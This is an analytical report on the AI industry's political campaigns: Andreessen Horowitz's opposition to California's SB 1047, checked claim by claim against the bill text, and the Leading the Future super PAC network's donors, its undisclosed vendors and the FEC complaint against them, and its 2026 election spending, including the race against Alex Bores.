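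On 15 August Wiener amended the bill substantially. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes him saying he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". Some people thought the changes weakened the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The table compares the bill as Ramaswamy described it on 2 August with the version legislators passed at the end of the month (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

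| Provision | As Ramaswamy described it on 2 August | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Developer's certification | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer; civil penalties only |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | Covered above the same level if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
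| Shutdown duty | All covered models, but modified versions only if the developer controlled them | Only models and versions the developer controls |
| Changes to the computing thresholds | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, with approval from a nine-member board |
| Confidential reports | No protection from public records requests | Safety plans and audit reports exempt |

Most of these changes match complaints in Ramaswamy's letter, although Wiener was also dealing with other companies and with open-source developers. The firm still opposed the bill after the changes.

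### How the claims compare with the text

In late September the think tank Brookings (2024) published a commentary accusing opponents of misrepresenting the bill's safety standard, perjury clause, shutdown duty and scope. The commentary is right about the safety standard. Midha had claimed that developers must prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, but the bill required only reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy, the firm's own lawyer, contradicted its earlier claim in August by quoting this passage while arguing that the standard was too vague.

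The jail claim had a small basis in fact. Until the August amendments, an executive who knowingly lied in the safety certification could have been prosecuted for perjury. Y Combinator falsely described this as jail for failing to foresee misuse. Andreessen Horowitz's introduction to Midha's interview correctly tied the risk to misrepresenting a model, but Midha then warned that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI. Ramaswamy conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct and made a better argument, that executives would have to swear to uncertain forecasts and would list every imaginable risk to protect themselves. The amendments resolved the criminal part of this concern.

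A start-up's newly trained model fell under the bill only if training it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Ramaswamy called the dollar threshold "largely meaningless" because several start-ups the firm had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. But a company can raise that much without spending it on a single model, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations.

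To show how quickly the bill's reach would grow, Ramaswamy named three models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these companies was small, and Ramaswamy used the wrong threshold. The 3 × 10^25 figure applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The threshold for new models, including these three, was 10^26 operations.

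The firm also argued that any fixed amount of computing soon becomes ordinary, pointing to export controls from the 1990s that would now cover a smartphone. This is a good objection to a threshold based on computing alone, but cheaper computing makes a given model less likely to cost $100 million. Midha asked whether that cost included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The final text counts only computing, at average cloud prices when training starts. The firm is probably right that, as training budgets grow, more start-ups would eventually spend $100 million on one model, but a company with that budget can also pay for a safety plan.

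Ramaswamy found a gap in the rules for fine-tuning. Wiener had repeatedly told the firm that only models costing over $100 million were covered, yet a company that heavily fine-tuned one of those models could fall under the bill while spending less. The $10 million minimum narrowed this gap. Ramaswamy overstated the bill's reach by claiming that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The final text makes someone a developer only if they train a covered model or fine-tune one above both the computing and cost thresholds.

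The firm's claim about the shutdown duty also rested partly on poor drafting in the bill. Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would have ended open releases. Wiener maintained that the bill had never required this. According to Ramaswamy, however, the July text exempted copies outside the developer's control only if they had been modified. The final text exempts unmodified copies as well.

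The amendments did not resolve a more serious worry about open-source models. Developers still had to consider what others might do with modified copies, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies liable for downstream misuse would stop releasing open models. The final text excluded harm from information already publicly available and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, but developers still faced some legal risk. Legislators had to weigh that legal risk against the danger of open models, which developers cannot withdraw once released.

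Both sides overstated their case on civil liability. Wiener wrote that people can already sue any developer whose model harms them, and Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, said the same on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ramaswamy replied that contracts with users often block such claims, but the rule he cited concerns purely financial losses, whereas SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure. He was right that the bill created new duties and penalties. The penalties could reach 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Wiener had assured the firm that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but the bill as passed also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety.

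The veto left the prediction that companies would leave California untested. Wiener answered that moving would not help because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy objected that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer does not mention one. He also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. The two objections are in tension, because one assumes that a company could escape the law by moving and the other assumes that the law reached well beyond California.

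The Markup (2024) found that three of the bill's opponents, Meta, Microsoft and Google, wrote lengthy letters to legislators but said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Ramaswamy's letter does not discuss these protections.

### What the veto owed to the campaign

Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, an objection that resembles the firm's view that rules should address uses. He also warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

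He did not adopt the campaign's more alarming claims, and his message does not mention jail, open-source models or the shutdown duty. His point about smaller models supports covering more of them, while the firm wanted the law to cover none. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

Lovely calls the firm's campaign extraordinarily successful, and it brought unusual attention to a state bill. But OpenAI, several members of Congress and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed SB 1047, and the veto message doesn't show which of them persuaded Newsom. The firm's influence is easier to see in the amendments, which removed or narrowed several provisions its lawyer had specifically criticised.

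### From Sacramento to Washington

The firm made the same arguments in national politics. In March 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) advised the White House science office on how the United States could keep its lead in AI, and gave Little Tech an important role. *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0*, by the trade journalist Clark (2025), had already linked the founders' 2024 essay to the incoming administration's plans for deregulation and skilled immigration.

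In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, from August 2024, Sriram Krishnan interviewed Martin Casado, a fellow partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Casado had led much of the opposition to the bill, and Krishnan told listeners that he himself was "not a fan" of it and considered it harmful to start-ups. When Krishnan later became a White House adviser on AI, he already shared the firm's view of state safety laws, but his appointment is not evidence that the firm wrote the administration's preemption policy.

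The firm's constitutional argument became more prominent in 2025. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that in a blog post that year, the firm suggested some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from unfairly restricting trade with other states. Ramaswamy had made the same argument against SB 1047. He relied on a test under which a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, and argued that the bill's benefits were "essentially nil". California won one of the cases he cited, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), so the argument is far from certain to succeed. It is still useful to opponents of state AI laws, because the federal task force created in December 2025 to challenge those laws needs legal grounds.

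At the state level, the firm also worked through the American Innovators Network, a coalition it helps fund, which campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. The coalition's name and its talk of small firms suggest a group of start-ups. New Yorkers who received its text messages would have had to look it up to learn that a large investor helped fund it.

### How the press covered the firm's interest

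Reporters noticed early on that Andreessen Horowitz's holdings were at odds with its language. In the summer of 2024, while the firm was calling SB 1047 a gift to large companies, Transformer pointed out that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta had expressed concerns. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both claimed to represent small companies, each owned part of OpenAI.

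Lovely's commentary traced the firm's claims through other people's statements. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown duty would devastate open-source developers, without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her new $1 billion company. Pelosi then cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi. Li may well have held this view anyway, but readers needed to know about the investment to judge it. Lovely also recalled a 2023 letter to President Biden in which the firm claimed that researchers had "resolved" the problem of understanding how AI models work internally. Casado later retracted the claim.

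Other critics relied more on claims about the firm's motives. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argued that consumer protection would hurt the firm's investments and that many venture capitalists would prefer "autocracy to accountability". The first claim is plausible for some of the companies the firm has invested in, but the second is a serious accusation about people's political beliefs, which a list of investments cannot support.

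The firm answered Wiener at length, but neither it nor Casado responded to Lovely's request for comment. In his letter, Ramaswamy rejected the charge of fearmongering and presented the firm's investments as a source of "keen insight" into AI. He was open about the number of AI companies in its funds but did not mention that OpenAI was one of them. Beneath its online posts, the firm links to a list of its investments and explains that the list omits any company that has not given permission for disclosure. Outsiders can therefore tell that the firm has a large stake in AI, but they cannot calculate the stake's full size.

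## Leading the Future's donors, structure and hidden vendors

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz extended its fight against state AI laws to congressional elections. The firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and a few other technology investors funded Leading the Future, which registered as a federal super PAC on 15 August. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the group as the first big AI super PAC.

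Unlike a trade association, a super PAC must name its donors. It is harder to find out how much money the whole network has and which firms it pays.

### Aims, leaders and structure

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital consultancy. Vlasto comes from Democratic politics. He was a press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, before he joined Fairshake.

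Both men say they want one national set of rules. In January 2026, the news site NOTUS reported their argument that AI leadership would shape growth and national security, and that lawmakers should not let "demagoguery" distract them. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Reuters it was looking for members of Congress who would advance a "strong, responsible" federal framework. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws, although a federal framework could also be strict, as the FRONTIER Act would be.

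Leading the Future mostly collects money and passes it on. American Mission, which registered on 20 August 2025, buys advertisements in Republican races, and Think Big, which registered on 15 October, does so in Democratic ones. Their mission statements are nearly identical apart from the name of the party. There is also a state committee, American Mission Florida.

Build American AI, Leading the Future's 501(c)(4) nonprofit arm, promotes the industry's case to the public, partly through paid influencers. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, and its president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

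### Money announced and money filed

The network's announcements cover all its groups, including the nonprofit, while the filings below cover only Leading the Future's account unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Date | Total the network announced | Leading the Future's receipts to date | Cash held |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "$100M and counting", as The Washington Post put it | No report due yet | No report due yet |
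| 31 December 2025 | $125 million | $50.3 million | $39.3 million; network claimed $70 million in all |
| 31 March 2026 | Over $140 million, announced by April | About $75 million | About $51 million |
| 30 June 2026 | No new figure | About $75 million | $31.5 million |
| October 2026 | No new figure | Over $75 million | $34 million across the network |

The December figures come from NOTUS. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* give the cash figures for March and June. The receipts for those months follow from the 2025 total and the $25 million that Leading the Future raised in the first quarter. The October receipts come from Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει*, a Greek article based on MarketWatch's reporting. The October cash figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI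 Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of federal filings.

At the end of 2025, the announced total was $125 million, but donors had given the network's federal super PACs only about $51 million, including $750,000 that went directly to the affiliates. These donations do not account for about $74 million of the announced total.

Some of it may have gone to the nonprofit Build American AI, but probably not all. The network claimed $70 million in cash, of which the three super PACs held about $50 million, so the nonprofit side had at most about $20 million. To account for the whole gap, Build American AI would have had to raise $74 million and spend over $50 million of it by the end of December, though it had appeared only that autumn.

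Pledges better explain most of the difference. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders paid another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million, but The New York Times later reported that they had withdrawn the pledge, according to Reuters. If the network counted both sums in its 2025 total, the remaining gap is about $24 million, close to what the nonprofit side seems to have held in cash.

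The April announcement supports this reading. If the $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had been new money, the network's total should have risen from $125 million to at least $150 million, but the network claimed only "more than $140 million". This inference relies on rounded totals. Build American AI's tax return for 2025, which must show the group's income, would help test it.

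NOTUS also lists a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Build American AI in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the filing. The super PAC's receipts exceeded its year-end cash by only $11 million, and $10 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission.

### Who gave the money

Two groups of donors supplied almost all of Leading the Future's money. Reuters reported the large totals below in October 2026, and the smaller gifts appear in filings made by April.

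| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million combined |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, half from each |
| Ron Conway, a venture capitalist | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, apparently controlled by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
| Perplexity, an AI company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |

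Several published accounts give much higher totals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts gifts from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that seeks stronger enforcement of campaign finance law, gives the same total in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The complaint lists $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder.

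That list probably counts the same $50 million twice, once under the firm and once under the two men who own it. Leading the Future had paid out only about $24 million by April, so if it had received $125 million, it would have held about $100 million in cash. It reported $51 million. The network's own announcement of $125 million seems to match only by coincidence, since that figure included the nonprofit and predated the firm's 2026 gifts.

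Reports that list donors by company also obscure the size of the gifts. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) mentions the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir together, although the recorded gift from Lonsdale's company is one hundredth of what the Brockmans gave.

### OpenAI's connection

OpenAI told Wired in May 2026 that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. OpenAI has also said that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. Greg Brockman's spokesperson declined to discuss the donations with Reuters.

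But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, was reportedly involved in conceiving the group. Lehane had earlier helped to launch Fairshake. He reportedly held talks with Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz before Leading the Future began.

OpenAI's denial and the reports about Lehane could both be accurate if he was acting privately. If he worked on the plan as part of his job, OpenAI did provide a kind of support, and its statement to Wired was too broad. The public record does not show which is true.

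Brockman's gift is similarly hard to separate from OpenAI. He has described his political spending as serving the company's mission, and Lehane reportedly advised him on it. OpenAI also shares the network's main demand, that only the federal government regulate AI. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being "pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and OpenAI's executives have since called for federal safety rules. Critics quoted by Reuters see a contradiction between these calls and the candidates his money supports. The contradiction is weaker if Brockman wants firm federal rules in place of state ones and Leading the Future supports candidates who want them too.

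Calling Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC still goes too far. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans. The firm owns part of OpenAI but has many other AI investments to protect. The donors listed in the complaint do not include OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) blurs the distinction by counting OpenAI, Anthropic and several executives and investors together as donors of over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups.

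### From donor to unnamed vendor

Someone who sees a Think Big advertisement can, with some effort, trace the money back to its donors. The advertisement names Think Big, whose filings list Leading the Future as its main donor. Leading the Future's filings name Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans.

The transfers between the committees are public as well. Leading the Future gave Think Big and American Mission $5 million each in 2025, $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million each in the second. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, according to Koltai, of which $40 million went to these two affiliates. American Mission Florida received $3 million of the rest.

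Finding out who earned the money is much harder. On 29 January 2026, for example, Think Big reported a $266,025 payment for polling to Lantern Production Consultants, a Delaware company with no website. If Lantern hired another firm to do the work, that firm's name does not appear in the filing.

American Mission has a similar arrangement with another Delaware company, Summit Ridge Media Group. According to the complaint's tables, which run to late April 2026, Summit Ridge received payments for television and digital advertising, text messages, website services and a bank fee. Lantern received payments for a wider range of work, including polling, research, direct mail, print advertising and several kinds of consulting.

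Some of the amounts look like bills passed on from other firms. Think Big paid Lantern $20,025 for "strategy consulting" three times, $40,025 for "community media engagement" and $170,025 for polling. Think Big also reported a separate $25 payment processing fee on 13 February. The extra $25 on each round sum could be a fee Lantern charged for forwarding money to other firms. Lantern could also have added the fee to its own invoices, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

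### The complaint of May 2026

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint against Think Big and American Mission on 5 May 2026. The complaint alleges that they broke the law by naming Lantern and Summit Ridge as the recipients of money that was really going to other firms. It does not accuse them of hiding donors.

By then Think Big had paid Lantern $6.5 million, or 96.8 per cent of its spending. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $4.15 million, including overheads, or about 95 per cent of its spending. The complaint gives American Mission's figure as 94.4 per cent, but that counts only payments for election advertisements. Both super PACs bought all their election advertising through these companies.

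The Federal Election Campaign Act requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, and the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Voters can use this information to see whom a campaign employs. It also helps enforce the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates, because a consultant who works for both could share one's plans with the other.

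The act does not make a committee list every subcontractor. In a 1983 opinion on Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC allowed the campaign to report payments to its media firm without itemising what that firm paid to others. It relied on three facts about the firm:

- it was separate from the campaign, with no shared staff
- it negotiated its contract at arm's length, as an independent business would
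- it did not have to work full time for the campaign and expected to have other clients

Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge are nothing like that firm. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying advertisements. The address each super PAC reported for its vendor is a mail centre in Nevada. Neither company appears to advertise its services, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients of theirs outside the network. Summit Ridge's only other known client was American Mission Florida, whose only other payments went to a bank.

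The evidence is strongest on the companies' lack of other clients. A new business may have only one client at first, but it is unusual for a company a few weeks old to sell everything from polling to direct mail. The evidence is weaker on who controls the companies. The complaint infers from the shared registration date and similar arrangements that people connected to the network "almost certainly" helped to create them, but acknowledges that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. An investigation could settle the question by examining contracts and bank records.

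The complaint asks the FEC to find "reason to believe" that the super PACs broke the law. The FEC needs this finding to open an investigation, but the finding does not establish a violation.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons vendors might want to stay hidden. Some may fear criticism for working against AI regulation. Others may worry about losing clients, because politicians press consultants to work for only one party and Leading the Future supports both. These motives are plausible but speculative, since nobody has identified the firms.

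The practice isn't limited to AI money. The same article describes complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC that spent in Democratic primaries, and against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. Both allegedly sent most of their spending through obscure companies.

### Earlier cases

The complaint describes several earlier cases in which the FEC acted against hidden payments, usually with better evidence of who was involved. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid other vendors through a firm that one of its officials had started and that worked from the campaign's headquarters. The campaign settled with the FEC in 1998. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted that he had paid a telephone firm through his media company because the firm had links to David Duke, a white supremacist. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which settled in 2017, used a consulting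 company to hide payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her.

In the closest precedent, Campaign Legal Center alleged in 2020 that Donald Trump's campaign and a related fundraising committee had used two companies to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in payments to vendors and staff. Campaign officials had apparently created one of the companies, American Made Media Consultants, according to Campaign Legal Center's account of the case. The FEC said it lacked the votes to open an investigation.

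In that case, three Republican commissioners wrote that a committee must report a subcontractor only if the company it paid directly was merely a conduit for the money. Campaign Legal Center thinks this reading is mistaken. Its complaint against the AI super PACs could succeed even under this narrow reading, because it describes Lantern and Summit Ridge as payment clearinghouses. But the group would have to prove that the two companies did little more than forward money, and the Trump complaint failed despite much more direct signs of a link between the campaign and the company.

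Campaign Legal Center sued over the dismissal and lost. Its 2026 complaint describes that lawsuit as ongoing, but according to the FEC, a federal appeals court upheld the lower court's dismissal of the suit on 5 January 2024.

### The network's reply and the FEC's paralysis

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, according to Bot Mutiny. It did not respond to Sledge's October request for comment. Vlasto is a respondent to the complaint in his capacity as Think Big's treasurer.

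The payments continued after the complaint. By late October, Think Big had spent $21.3 million through Lantern, and American Mission had spent $17.4 million through Summit Ridge. The combined total is more than three and a half times the amount Campaign Legal Center had counted in the spring. The network may be confident that the arrangement is lawful, or it may have seen little risk in continuing because nobody at the FEC could order it to stop.

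The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a fine, and it has had fewer since May 2025. President Trump removed one commissioner and others resigned, leaving two Democrats. Staff still publish financial reports and accept complaints, but the commission has not voted to resolve an enforcement case since it lost its quorum. CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* reports that the backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Because it lacks a quorum, the commission has neither investigated the complaint against Think Big and American Mission nor made a finding on it.

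The FEC may soon be able to act. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported that a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 1 December 2026, and that the full Senate seemed likely to confirm them before the Democrats took control. Their confirmation would give the commission exactly four members, all of whom would have to agree before it could investigate. Nearly a third of the waiting cases are close to a five-year time limit and may take priority. The payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge began in December 2025, so the commission would have until December 2030 to deal with the earliest of them.

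## Leading the Future in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future and its affiliates spent most of their campaign money on primaries. They promoted dozens of candidates in both parties, but spent their largest single sum trying to keep Alex Bores out of Congress.

### How the network chose its races

When it launched its first advertisements, Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". People with very different views on regulation could accept that description, so it doesn't explain why the network picked particular districts.

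In the spring of 2026, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three districts were reliably Republican, but each man faced primary rivals, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The primary winner in such a district usually goes to Congress. Spending also has more effect in a primary, because many voters don't know the candidates and can't rely on party labels.

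The network did much the same in Democratic seats. It spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean win a primary in Illinois and planned a seven-figure campaign for Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) reported that the network also put $500,000 into Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary in North Carolina. Buckhout was an exception because she would have to beat a sitting Democrat in November.

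Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which filed the complaint about the network's vendors, thinks the network judged candidates mainly on whether they would allow data centres or deregulate AI. He told Scripps News, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, that party mattered little. By September the network had spent in 36 House and Senate races, with clusters in Georgia, New York and Texas, where companies are building many data centres.

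Many of the candidates had little record on AI, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, so Ghosh's explanation doesn't cover every case. The network may have valued their goodwill more than their past positions. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that it wanted "a few friends in Congress", because a few members can be enough to block a law. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

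### Why the advertisements seldom mentioned AI

American Mission, the network's Republican arm, ran its first advertisement for a candidate in December 2025. The ad promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer running for Congress in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The network used the same approach in Illinois, where Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto groups only occasionally alluded to their industries in television advertisements and fliers.

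By August the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements paid for with AI money. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that most did not discuss AI. The collection includes advertisements from the rival Public First network, which also used generic messages. One of its super PACs promoted Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah by quoting President Trump's praise for her.

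Public opinion is a likely reason. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Promising lighter regulation would probably have lost votes, whereas advertisements about Trump, China or local jobs could win them. The candidate would still know who had paid for the advertisements, but voters had little chance to consider the issue that motivated the donors.

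### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir data scientist, co-wrote the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary would effectively decide the seat.

A month later, Leading the Future pledged to stop him and called this payback for his work on the bill, according to an article reposted by Encode AI. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, began advertising against him on 10 December. The Public First network, which Anthropic helps fund, later spent heavily to support him.

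| Date | Leading the Future network, against Bores | Public First network, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | At most $2.1 million | $484,000 |
| Shortly before the 23 June primary | More than $7.5 million | More than $7.5 million |
| Whole campaign | Just over $8 million | About $13 million |

The tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* provides the March figures. Its $2.1 million covers all AI-linked spending against Democrats, so no more than that was spent against Bores. The Los Angeles Times provides the June figures. For the whole campaign, Sledge counted a combined $21.3 million from the two networks, and subtracting Think Big's $8 million leaves about $13 million for Bores. NDTV Profit puts his support from Public First at $15 million, which may be the group's own figure.

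Two other super PACs helped him. Dream NYC, whose biggest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, spent more than $1.7 million. You Can Push Back, created by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million, according to WUWM. Together with Public First's $13 million, this brought his outside support to almost $17 million, about twice what Think Big spent against him.

None of the AI money was spent directly on promoting his rivals. They included the lawyer George Conway, the Kennedy descendant Jack Schlossberg and another state Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The race was one of the most expensive House primaries on record, and the candidates also raised their own money.

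The advertisements about Bores did discuss AI. In an early one, his opponents warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". By June they were also attacking his character. They told voters that the super PAC of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to support Bores's first Assembly campaign in 2022. In one advertisement they asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

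That question would hurt Bores only among voters who wanted someone to look after AI safety. Public First appealed to the same voters by presenting him as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of unregulated AI and written a law to address them. The patchwork argument may be more persuasive to legislators and businesses than to Manhattan Democrats.

On 23 June Bores narrowly lost to Lasher.

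### Did the attacks help him?

*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the primary, argued that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future began attacking him. WUWM reported around the same time that the advertisements, mailings and text messages seemed mainly to have raised his profile. Bores and Lasher led in late polls. Bores used the attacks in his own campaign, telling voters that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

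The attacks plausibly helped a little-known legislator stand out in a field that included a Kennedy. But by June his supporters had spent at least as much as his opponents, so his position in the late polls can't show what the attacks did on their own. The messages WUWM described also came from both sides.

The first three months offer a better test, because Bores's supporters had spent less than $500,000 by early March. A rise for Bores between early December and March in surveys by the same pollster would support Piper's claim, but polling was too patchy for that comparison, and different pollsters had different candidates ahead. Even a clear rise could have had other causes, such as news coverage of the fight or the withdrawal of several candidates.

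His defeat is also weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher had Nadler's endorsement and a strong base on the Upper West Side, and could have won without Think Big's help. The attacks could also have raised Bores's profile in the winter and cost him votes in June. One election doesn't show how he would have done without them, and there is no comparable case because Leading the Future attacked no other candidate on a similar scale.

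The network also gained little on policy from the result. When an interviewer asked Bores how he and Lasher differed, he could not name any policy disagreement. Molly White, an independent researcher who follows technology money in politics, told WUWM that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. That message may have reached some, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that supporters of AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the primary.

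According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected strongly after the Bores race, and Greg Brockman then withdrew his second pledge to the network.

### What The Intercept counted

Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, published on 29 October, combined Federal Election Commission records with independent ratings of how close each race was likely to be. He found that the two AI networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, 42 per cent of it to support or oppose Bores.

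Only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. They spent $8.5 million in the general-election period, according to The Intercept, bringing their total to about $59 million. If the 5 per cent refers to that total, about $3 million went to contested races and the other $5.5 million to races with a clear favourite.

These figures leave out the last days before the vote, when super PACs often spend heavily. They also combine two networks with different aims. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million. That leaves about $23 million for Public First, which spent more than half of its primary money on Bores, compared with about 29 per cent for Leading the Future.

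The analysis counts only direct spending on races, not spending on the networks' other activities. NDTV Profit's total of at least $54 million for Leading the Future alone must include other kinds of spending.

### Why the win rate misleads

NDTV Profit reported shortly after the election that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates (85 per cent) backed by Leading the Future had won. This media count was not certified, and news organisations had not yet called two of the races, including Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi.

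A fund could reach this figure with almost no influence. If it backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight in close races, it would also have 41 winners out of 48 if seven of those eight lost.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future mostly supported general-election candidates in seats seen as safe. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Wired, reported in *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. Post-election coverage singled out four candidates the group backed in contested or unexpectedly close races.

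| Candidate | Race | Support from the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina, Senate | More than $2 million from American Mission, besides money from Building the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana, 1st House district | More than $500,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina, 1st House district | More than $500,000 | Lost |
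| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida, 25th House district | More than $300,000, in the primary | Won |

Only one of these four candidates won, compared with 40 of the other 44. The four are not a complete list of close races, and reporters tend to notice expensive failures. Even so, the network's high overall win rate clearly came from the less competitive seats. Some seats that had looked safe also became competitive during the year. In the spring, Fox News had described Flint's district as reliably Republican, and few people expected a close Senate race in South Carolina.

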